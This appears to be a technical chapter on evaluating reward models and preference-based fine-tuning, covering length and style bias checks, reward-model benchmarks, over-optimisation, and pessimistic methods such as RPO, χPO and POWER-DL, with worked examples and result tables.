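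The first check for length bias is the accuracy of a rule that always picks the longer response. On Kirin's test pairs this rule gets 52.9%, so length alone can't explain the model's 64.7%. The second check compares the model's accuracy on pairs where the preferred response is longer with its accuracy on pairs where the preferred response is shorter. A model that always picks the longer response gets 100% and 0%. A smaller gap is harder to interpret, since people may like detail, and the two responses may be nearly equal in quality in the pairs that the shorter one wins. Comparing annotator agreement in the two groups helps to distinguish these cases.

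RM-Bench, a 2024 benchmark, tests whether style misleads a reward model by varying the presentation of good and bad answers. It includes weak answers restyled to look more polished, as *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough* (2026) explains. In its easy pairs the better answer looks more polished, and in its hard pairs the worse one does. In results reprinted in *Patterning in Practice* (2026), Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B-v0.2 gets 88.9% of the easy pairs right and 42.1% of the hard ones, which is worse than guessing. A newer and smaller model, Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, gets 91.9% and 70.1%. When *Patterning in Practice* applied its own debiasing method to a similar model, accuracy rose from 42.4% to 52.6% on hard pairs and fell from 87.6% to 82.0% on easy ones. Some loss on easy pairs is expected, because choosing the more polished answer gives the right result there.

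Developers can edit a response without changing its quality, such as by turning bullet points into sentences, and count how often the model's ranking flips. For a baseline, they need to count flips without any edit, because rankings can change between identical runs. When Kirin ran one model twice on the same 8,552 pairs, the ranking flipped for 311, possibly because of rounding. It also helps to check that the model receives the whole response. In an earlier version of Kirin's test, cutting off the ends of long conversations removed the only part where the replies differed, which made 615 of 8,000 pairs identical.

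### Refitting the model

If the data determine the scores well, fitting the model again should give nearly the same score differences. Training with new random seeds shows how much the result depends on the starting weights and the order of the batches. Training on a resampled dataset, with whole prompts drawn with replacement, also shows how much the result depends on which prompts are in the data.

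Fits must be compared on the difference between their scores for two responses to the same prompt, because the additive constant is arbitrary. If one fit gives a difference of 2 and another gives −1, they disagree about which response is better. The next step is to look for a pattern in the pairs where the fits disagree. Disagreement only on medical questions, for example, suggests that the dataset has too few informative medical comparisons, or that they are poorly connected.

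Results can also disagree because a fit stopped before it converged. An outside reviewer found that three of Kirin's four probe fits had stopped at an iteration limit, so their results changed with the number of processor threads. When fitted to convergence, the probes gave identical results with one thread and with eight.

Agreement among the refits is less informative than disagreement, because they all learn the same annotators' biases, as the members of an ensemble do. Refitting only the last layer takes less compute but makes the scores look more stable than they are.

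### Responses from unfamiliar models

A reward model usually has to score text from a policy whose responses are not in the dataset. The closest offline test is to remove every pair that involves certain language models, train on the rest, and test on the removed pairs. If the 17 models in HelpSteer3-Preference all appeared equally often in random pairings, holding out two of them would reserve 23% of the pairs for testing. It is best to hold out the strongest models, since a policy should improve as it trains.

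The source of the labels also matters. *Preference Leakage* (2025) examines how AI judges tend to favour models trained on text generated by the same judge or a related one. If GPT-4 labelled the data, a test set full of answers from models trained on GPT-4's output may overstate the accuracy of a reward model that has only learned to prefer GPT-4's style.

A reward model can clearly separate the preferred and rejected responses in a dataset and still score new responses poorly. *Rufus-Air* (2026), a published training recipe, compared several preference datasets by how far apart an existing reward model scored their preferred and rejected responses. HelpSteer3 had the widest gap, but its prompts were broad and complex, and the reward model scored the policy's own answers to them inconsistently. The team therefore used prompts from HH-RLHF for the final stage.

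### What the benchmarks measure

Benchmarks let developers compare reward models on the same labelled responses. The first widely used one, RewardBench, appeared in 2024, and *Fast-Slow Thinking RM* (2026) describes scores on it as close to saturation. *Skywork-Reward* (2024) also found leakage, with RewardBench prompts appearing in its own training data and in other popular preference datasets. Its models scored higher after retraining on a cleaned version of the data, so the overlap had not inflated their earlier scores.

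*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is a harder test with 1,865 prompts, about 70% of them unpublished questions from real users. Five of its six parts cover factual accuracy, following exact instructions, mathematics, safety and staying on topic. In these, the model must score one correct response above three wrong ones, so guessing gets 25%. The sixth part covers questions with several right answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow. Every right answer should outscore every wrong one, and the gap between right and wrong answers should be larger than the gaps among the right ones.

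The best model in the 2025 paper, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, scored 84.1% overall but only 66.3% on exact instructions. The Stanford AIMS Lab, whose database has results for 188 models, lists the benchmark as not yet saturated. *Diffusion Reward Models* compared about two dozen models on RewardBench 2 and four other benchmarks in September 2026. Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B came first on all of them, well ahead of an older model with almost nine times as many parameters:

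| Benchmark | What the model must do | Skywork V2, 8B (%) | Nemotron, 70B (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench 2 | Pick the one correct response of four | 78.2 | 76.7 |
| PPE, preference part | Predict people's votes | 70.6 | 64.2 |
| PPE, correctness part | Find correct answers in maths, code and knowledge | 75.1 | 63.2 |
| RMB, pairs | Judge helpfulness and harmlessness | 81.2 | 64.9 |
| RM-Bench | Notice small errors and ignore style | 82.6 | 72.2 |
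| JudgeBench | Judge correctness on hard problems | 73.4 | 65.8 |

The general chatbots in that comparison were GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, both from 2024, so it doesn't measure how well current chatbots judge. The 8-billion-parameter version of Multi-Head ProbeRM, from November 2026, scored 69.5% on RewardBench 2 and 65.3% on JudgeBench. It trades some accuracy for five separate scores that a developer can inspect.

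Newer benchmarks serve narrower purposes. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) lists Long-form RewardBench, which tests models on whole documents and varies where the error occurs, and Personalized RewardBench, which tests whether a model can follow one user's criteria when the responses are about equally good. *Multimodal RewardBench 2* (Hu, Askari-Hemmat and colleagues, 2025) covers responses that mix text and images.

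### Does a high score predict a good policy?

A reward model's benchmark score predicts how well it will choose answers if the policy stays fixed and the reward model only picks from the policy's answers. Malik and colleagues had 113 reward models each choose the best of 16 answers to questions from seven standard tests. The correlation between a model's RewardBench 2 score and the quality of its choices was 0.87.

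The evidence is much weaker for reinforcement learning. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) had already found that, among top models, scores on the first RewardBench correlated negatively with the quality of the trained policy. Malik and colleagues trained policies with 17 reward models. Very low scores predicted poor policies, but reward models scoring from 49.8% to 68.5% produced about equally good ones. Results dropped sharply when the reward model and the policy started from different base models, or when the reward model had been trained on different prompts, even if its benchmark score was high. Malik and colleagues therefore advise copying a top model's training recipe instead of using the model itself.

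*Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) also found RewardBench useful but not always predictive. Its 7-billion-parameter reward model pushed the policy towards longer answers, while the 72-billion-parameter one kept lengths stable. *R-Align* (2026) trained the same policy with two generative judges that had similar scores on three benchmarks. With one of them, the policy's performance collapsed while its reward kept rising.

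Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*. Accuracy counts every wrongly ranked pair equally, but some errors affect training more than others. If both responses score below the policy's current average, training generally makes both less likely, whichever scores higher. Errors about responses that the policy almost never writes also have little effect. Scoring a mediocre response too low can even help, because the policy may otherwise converge on common, mediocre answers before it finds rare, excellent ones.

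They turn this into a "harm-aware" accuracy, which does not count a wrong ranking as an error if every rejected response scores below the policy's average. For example, if that average is 2 and the preferred response scores 1, a rejected response scoring 1.5 does not count as an error, but one scoring 3 does. In tests with 13 reward models and four policies, this measure usually predicted the policy's improvement better than ordinary accuracy did, but its correlation with that improvement stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative. These tests used another reward model in place of the true preferences, though the pattern was similar when a GPT model judged the results.

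A benchmark is therefore good for ruling out poor reward models. To choose among the rest, a developer needs labelled pairs of the policy's own responses and, if possible, a short training run whose results people or an independent judge evaluate.

### Symptoms, causes and next steps

| Symptom | Likely cause | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy falls sharply when the split keeps prompts together | Related records on both sides of the old split | Discard the old result and count the prompts that cross the new split |
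| Accuracy is above the ceiling set by annotator agreement | Leakage, or the preferred response always comes first | Check the split and test both orders |
| Accuracy is far below 50% | Linked records with opposite labels, reversed labels, or a misleading shortcut | Split by pair and read some of the errors |
| Accuracy is good but held-out loss is poor | Scores too far apart, often from overfitting | Rescale on validation data, or train for fewer epochs |
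| Calibration is good but accuracy is poor | Nearly the same prediction for every pair | Check for cut-off or identical inputs, then try better features or more data |
| The choice changes when the responses swap places | Position bias | Average over both orders |
| Accuracy drops when the better response is shorter or plainer | A length or style shortcut | Add pairs in which the plainer response wins |
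| Refits disagree throughout | Training stopped too early, or too little data | Check convergence, then the effect of dataset size |
| Refits disagree on one topic | Few or poorly connected comparisons there | Add data on that topic, or treat those scores as uncertain |
| Accuracy drops on responses from new models | Narrow coverage of source models | Add pairs from more models, especially strong ones |
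| The benchmark score is high but the trained policy is poor | A different base model or different prompts, or errors on responses the policy often writes | Retrain the reward model from the policy's base model and test it on the policy's responses |

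## Using the estimate to choose new responses

A reward model can rank recorded pairs well and still lead to bad choices of response. Choosing the response with the highest estimated score favours responses whose scores are overestimated. Suppose 100 responses to a prompt are equally good, and their estimated scores have independent, normally distributed errors with mean zero and standard deviation 0.5. The highest estimate will typically be about 1.25 points too high. With 1,000 responses, the error will be about 1.6 points.

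The problem is worse when some scores are less certain than others. Suppose one response has a true score of 1, which the data determine almost exactly, and 20 others have true scores of 0 and estimates with standard errors of 1. At least one of the 20 will have a higher estimate than the good response about 97% of the time. The simplest form of pessimism, subtracting two standard errors from every estimate before choosing, cuts this to about 3%.

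Training a policy on the estimated score is a similar search over far more responses. It can lead to over-optimisation, in which the estimated score keeps rising while the true quality falls. Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, found on four datasets that quality first rose and then fell as training moved policies away from the starting model.

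### One unlucky vote

More data doesn't always solve the problem. Zhu and colleagues give an example with four responses and a linear score θ·φ, where the true weights are θ = (−1, 0.1, 0.9). The third feature is zero for every response, so only the first two weights affect the score. Of n comparisons, n − 1 are between responses 1 and 2, and one is between responses 2 and 3. Response 4, the best of the four, is not in any comparison.

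Response 2 is a point worse than response 3, so it wins their single comparison with probability 0.27. The table shows what follows if it does win, for n = 10,001 and an estimate of θ₂ that happens to be exactly right:

| Response | First two features | True score | Maximum-likelihood score | Worst plausible score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 1 | −0.9 | 1.46 | −1.38 |
| 2 | 1, 0 | −1.0 | 1.36 | −1.48 |
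| 3 | 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0, 1 | 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.06 |

The 10,000 comparisons of responses 1 and 2 determine θ₂ precisely but contain no information about θ₁, which depends on the one remaining vote. That vote raises the estimate of θ₁ as far as Zhu and colleagues' limit on the size of θ allows. Whenever the estimate of θ₁ is positive, response 1 outscores response 4 and response 2 outscores response 3. The maximum-likelihood choice is then response 1 or 2, each at least a point worse than response 4. This happens 27% of the time, so the average loss is about 0.27 however large n becomes.

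The theorem states that the loss is at least 0.1 for every n > 1. The written proof assumes n > 500, but this assumption is unnecessary. In small, very lopsided datasets, the limit on θ can make θ₁ negative despite the unlucky vote, but this happens too rarely to bring the average loss close to 0.1.

The example depends on there being only one comparison of the second kind, even as the number of the first kind grows. If 1% of the 10,000 records compared responses 2 and 3, the estimate of θ₁ would almost always have the right sign. Real datasets are rarely this extreme, but they contain features that only a handful of pairs provide information about, and training may lead a policy to produce responses with those features.

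### Choosing by the worst plausible score

The last column of the table gives the lowest score reasonably compatible with the data, measured relative to response 3. The 95% interval for θ₂ runs from 0.06 to 0.14. One vote hardly restricts θ₁, which could be as low as −1.48. Response 4 has the highest value in this column, and it is the correct choice even though no judge ever saw it. Responses 4 and 3 differ in the same feature as responses 1 and 2, so the recorded comparisons measure the difference between them.

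This caution can lead to a worse choice. If the vote had been right and θ₁ were +1, response 1 would be the best, with a score of 1.1. The pessimistic rule would still choose response 4, which would score one point lower.

For linear scores in general, the method of Zhu and colleagues has four steps:

1. Fit θ̂ by maximum likelihood, and compute Σ, the average of δₖδₖᵀ over the records, where δₖ is again the feature difference.
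2. Form a confidence set of every θ for which √((θ − θ̂)ᵀ(Σ + λI)(θ − θ̂)) ≤ f. Here λ is a small constant and f comes from the bound on the parameter error given earlier.
3. For each candidate policy, average the features of the responses it would give and subtract a fixed baseline v. Call the result u. The policy's worst plausible value is u·θ̂ − f·√(uᵀ(Σ + λI)⁻¹u).
4. Choose the policy whose worst plausible value is highest.

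The method needs a baseline because comparisons only give information about differences between responses. If every response shares some feature, no comparison can measure its weight, and without a baseline the penalty for that feature would be enormous. Zhu and colleagues suggest using the most common feature vector in the data. Step 3 also picks one worst θ for the whole policy, which is less cautious than picking a separate one for each response.

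The guarantee concerns the average true reward lost by choosing this policy, π̂, instead of the best policy, π*. The loss is the sum of three differences:

[true(π*) − worst(π*)] + [worst(π*) − worst(π̂)] + [worst(π̂) − true(π̂)]

The second difference can't be positive, because π̂ has the highest worst-case value. The third can't be positive if the true θ is in the confidence set. The loss is therefore at most the first difference, which is no more than 2f·√(u*ᵀ(Σ + λI)⁻¹u*), where u* is the vector u for the best policy. This bound doesn't depend on how well the data measure the other policies.

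If the data keep covering the best policy as they grow, this bound shrinks like √(m/n) for m features and n records. Zhu and colleagues prove that no method can beat that rate by more than a constant factor on every problem with the same coverage. The argument also works with any other policy in place of π*, so if the best policy is poorly covered, the pessimistic choice still does nearly as well as the best of the well-covered ones.

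### Coverage of a single policy

A neural reward model has no fixed feature vectors from which to compute Σ. In *Provable Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Zhan, Uehara and colleagues (2024) instead define the confidence set as every reward function whose log-likelihood is within a fixed distance of the maximum. They then choose the policy with the largest worst-case advantage over a baseline distribution of responses.

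Their measure of coverage for a target policy π is the largest value, over all reward functions in the class, of

(error in the average reward gap between π and the baseline) / (typical error in score differences on recorded pairs)

Call this C, or zero if the ratio is never positive. If the class contains the true reward and all rewards are bounded, the loss relative to π is, with high probability, at most a constant times

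C · κ · √( (complexity of the class) / n )

where κ is large when preferences can be nearly certain. The bound needs C to be finite only for the policy one hopes to match. This is single-policy coverage. Methods that simply maximise the estimated reward generally need good coverage of every policy they might choose. If the recorded responses themselves serve as the baseline, C is zero for the policy that wrote them, so the result should be at least about as good as those responses.

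With that baseline, C is also at most the square root of the highest ratio between a response's probability under π and its probability in the data. The earlier responses A, B and C had reference probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, so the ratio is 5 for a policy that always produces the third. If the reference policy produced that response only 0.2% of the time, the ratio would be 500. The number of comparisons needed grows with C², so the guarantee could require 100 times as many.

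These ratios grow quickly with response length. If π gives each token of a 100-token response 1.1 times its probability under the data distribution, the ratio for the whole response is about 14,000. Zhan and colleagues show that dependence on whole-response ratios is unavoidable when the reward can be any function of the full response. C can be much smaller for a narrower class of reward functions.

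The method is hard to run as written because it must find the least favourable plausible reward function for each candidate policy. Zhan and colleagues suggest replacing the confidence set with a penalty, and most practical methods also use a penalty.

### A supervised loss on the preferred responses

Liu, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF*, start from a similar worst case and end with a small change to DPO. For each policy, an imagined adversary picks the reward function that minimises

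η · (average reward of the policy − average reward of a baseline − β · KL penalty) + loss on the recorded comparisons

When the adversary lowers the score of a well-covered response, the recorded labels become less probable, which raises the second term. The adversary can lower the score of a response that nobody compared without raising that term. The method chooses the policy that does best against this adversary.

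If the order of the two optimisations can be reversed, the best policy for each reward function has the same formula as in the derivation of DPO. Substituting this formula into the objective gives the DPO loss plus ηβ times −log π(y|x), averaged over baseline responses y. Liu and colleagues use the preferred responses as the baseline, so the extra term is an ordinary supervised training loss on those responses.

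The DPO loss alone can leave probability on responses that nobody compared. In Liu and colleagues' example, where a is preferred to b in the only comparison, the extra term moves all the probability to a.

They tested the method, RPO, on two models of about 7 billion parameters. The AlpacaEval 2.0 win rates correct for length:

| Starting model and data | Method | AlpacaEval 2.0 (%) | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
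| Mistral, UltraFeedback | DPO | 21.2 | 7.28 |
| Mistral, UltraFeedback | RPO | 23.3 | 7.38 |
| Gemma, a mixture of 7,000 pairs | DPO | 15.4 | 7.69 |
| Gemma, a mixture of 7,000 pairs | RPO | 15.5 | 7.92 |

RPO also beat DPO in 56% and 54% of direct comparisons on held-out prompts, but with only 150 prompts each, either result could be chance. The gains are consistent but small. RPO more clearly reduced likelihood displacement, keeping the probabilities of preferred responses notably higher during training than DPO did.

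The theory relies on reversing the two optimisations, which requires the class of reward functions to be convex or nearly so, meaning that some function in the class does at least as well as any mixture of two others. Linear scores satisfy this, but language models of a fixed size generally don't. *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan and colleagues, 2025) shows that without convexity, adding the supervised loss can fail to give a single-policy guarantee. Tang and colleagues point out that imitation is also a poor safeguard when both responses in a pair are bad.

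### A stronger penalty for rare responses

Zhu and colleagues saw the usual KL penalty as a practical form of pessimism. Huang and colleagues argue that it is too weak, because it grows only with the logarithm of the ratio z = π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x). They add a chi-squared penalty, which grows with the average of z itself. In the DPO loss, this replaces log z with z + log z:

−log σ( β(z⁺ + log z⁺) − β(z⁻ + log z⁻) )

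The method, χPO, also limits the difference inside σ to a fixed range.

Suppose the reference policy writes A 99% of the time and B 1% of the time, and the reward model scores B one point higher than A. With β = 0.1, the best policy under the KL penalty alone writes B 99.6% of the time, while the best policy under the combined penalty writes B 8.7% of the time. The second policy loses little if B's high score is a mistake, but it also gains little if B really is better. In that case, a developer would need a smaller β to benefit from B.

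Huang and colleagues measure coverage by the average of z over the policy's own responses, which is 99 for the first policy and 1.6 for the second. They prove that if β is well chosen, χPO's loss relative to any policy with coverage C shrinks like √(C/n), where n is the number of comparisons. In one of their examples, DPO's error shrinks only like 1/log n, even with the best β. Ignoring constants, at a million comparisons √(1/n) is 0.001 and 1/log n is 0.07.

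The proof assumes that the reference policy generated the recorded responses and that the policy class contains the optimum. The bound also grows exponentially with the range of the rewards, and the best β depends on quantities that a developer can't observe.

On Reddit summaries, χPO's advantage grew as the penalty became weaker and training longer. The figures are average win rates in percent over three runs, with standard errors between 0.2 and 3.9 points:

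| Epochs | DPO, β = 0.05 | χPO, β = 0.05 | DPO, β = 0.005 | χPO, β = 0.005 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55.8 | 56.5 | 14.7 | 50.6 |
| 2 | 50.3 | 56.1 | 3.4 | 52.8 |
| 4 | 38.0 | 48.0 | 0.5 | 51.6 |

Here the methods perform about equally well at their best settings, but a poor choice of β or training time reduces performance far less with χPO.

### Good responses that look bad

Pessimism protects against overestimated scores, but a score can also be too low. Suppose the starting model already gives an excellent answer most of the time, and the dataset compares that answer only once. If that answer loses to one that is one point worse, which happens 27% of the time, training will make it less likely.

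Rashidinejad and Tian (2024), in *Sail into the Headwind*, prove that popular methods have both problems. In their first example, the data cover the best of three responses well, but a single vote happens to favour a poor response. With rewards between 0 and 1, DPO, IPO and χPO (for β up to 1/3) all lose more than 0.15 in reward with probability at least about 10%, however large the dataset. In the second example, the starting policy is already the best available. The same methods, and DPO with a supervised loss, make it worse by more than 0.1 with probability at least 10%.

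The result for χPO doesn't contradict its guarantee, because the starting policy did not generate the recorded responses here. This is also usually true of public preference datasets.

POWER-DL handles overestimated and underestimated scores separately. To counter overestimated scores, it combines a worst-case reward with a weighted entropy term, −Σ w(y) π(y) log π(y), where the weights w(y) control how much each response counts. The entropy term favours spreading probability over several responses but doesn't require the policy to stay near the starting model, so the policy can learn from a well-covered response that the starting model rarely produces. To counter underestimated scores, POWER-DL gradually changes the labels during training so that untrustworthy pairs stop affecting the policy, which keeps the policy closer to its starting point.

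The two remedies conflict because staying close to the starting model preserves its bad answers as well as its good ones. In four set-ups, POWER-DL beat DPO by 4.5 to 13.0 points on AlpacaEval 2.0 and by 3.1 to 11.5 points on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult chatbot prompts. It also kept or improved accuracy on school mathematics, whereas other methods sometimes reduced it sharply.

### Reweighting the recorded pairs

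Another approach is to give more weight to recorded pairs that the current policy might have written. If μ is the distribution that produced the responses, the weight that makes the pairs representative of policy π is

w = π(y⁺|x) π(y⁻|x) / ( μ(y⁺|x) μ(y⁻|x) )

The policy's probabilities for recorded responses can be recomputed during training, without generating new text, and used to weight the comparisons. As explained earlier, such weights change what the fit estimates only if the preference model is misspecified. They then shift the model's errors from responses the policy now gives to those it has stopped giving.

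The cost is a loss of information. If all pairs are equally noisy, weighted data are worth about

(Σw)² / Σw²

equally weighted pairs. Ten pairs, one with a weight of 9 and nine with a weight of 1, give 18²/90 = 3.6. The standard error is then about 1.7 times as large as with equal weights. Capping the large weight at 3 raises the effective number to 8, but the pairs no longer represent the policy exactly.

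With long responses, the weights can easily become this uneven. If π and μ differ by an average of only 0.02 in log-probability per token, a pair of 200-token responses gets a weight of about 3,000 or 1/3,000. The exact weights also require μ, which nobody knows for human-written text such as Reddit comments. A developer can use the policy's own probability, averaged per token, as a rough substitute. Weighting doesn't help with types of response that are missing from the dataset.

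### Online against offline training

Generating new responses avoids this loss of information, even without new human labels. A reward model fitted to the recorded comparisons can label the new responses, and the policy can train on them. In 2024, Tang and colleagues compared this kind of online training with offline training on the same data.

One experiment compared offline and online training on four public datasets. For each dataset, an 11-billion-parameter preference model was trained on the data and used to relabel the recorded pairs, and its judgements were treated as the truth. The offline method trained a 770-million-parameter policy directly on the relabelled pairs. The online method trained a separate preference model on those pairs and used it to judge fresh responses from the policy. Both methods used the IPO loss. At the same KL divergence from the starting model, online training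 generally gave better responses, and its best result was higher than the offline method's on all four datasets.

Tang and colleagues then tested five explanations:

| Possible explanation | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh responses are more varied | Train offline on every pair from the online run, in random order | Little improvement, except on Chatbot Arena |
| The recorded responses are too weak | Train offline on pairs from the final online policy | Win rates stayed low |
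| Offline policies are worse at judging pairs | Compare accuracy on recorded pairs with the quality of responses | Offline policies judged better but wrote worse |
| Comparing two responses in the loss causes the gap | Imitate only the preferred response | The gap remained, except on Chatbot Arena |
| The policy is too small | Use 3 and 11 billion parameters | The gap narrowed slowly |

In an online run, each batch comes from roughly the current policy. The first test suggests that this order matters, since shuffling the data completely did harm, though shuffling it a little did not. Offline training worked best when at least one response in each pair came from the starting model or something close to it. Similarity to the starting model may therefore matter more than response quality when choosing a fixed dataset.

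The team used small models and simulated labels, and did not test new prompts. Later work has emphasized the separate reward model more. In the 2025 experiments described earlier, Swamy and colleagues traced the gap on summaries to the fact that judging summaries is easier to learn than writing them.

*Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation* (Zhang, Zhou and Cai, 2026) tests whether a reward model can help without new responses. Its method, DP3O, fits a reward model to the recorded pairs and then trains the policy on the same pairs with softened labels. If the reward model gives the recorded winner a probability of 0.7, the new label is α + (1 − α) × 0.7, which is 0.76 for α = 0.2. Setting α = 1 gives ordinary DPO.

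They compared it with iterative DPO, which generates new responses in three rounds and labels them with a reward model. The policy had 2.8 billion parameters, and a larger reward model supplied the true preferences. The figures are average win rates against the starting model's responses and the dataset's preferred responses:

| Labels flipped at random | DPO | DP3O | Iterative DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
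| None | 63.3 | 68.0 | 72.7 |
| 30% | 49.1 | 59.6 | 54.4 |
| 45% | 37.6 | 39.9 | 11.3 |

The paper describes DP3O as comparable to iterative DPO, but with clean labels it closes only half the gap between DPO and iterative DPO. DP3O took 1.55 hours to train, compared with 2.67 for iterative DPO and 0.92 for DPO. The remaining half of the gap may come from the fresh responses, though the experiment doesn't isolate their effect. On UltraFeedback, DP3O improved DPO's length-corrected AlpacaEval 2.0 win rate from 15.1% to 17.6% with Mistral 7B and from 18.2% to 19.3% with Llama 3 8B.

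Fresh responses stopped helping when the labels were very noisy. With 45% of labels flipped, iterative DPO's win rate fell from 19.3% after the first round to 11.3% after the third. The reward model had learned little from such data, and each new round trained the policy further on the reward model's mistakes.
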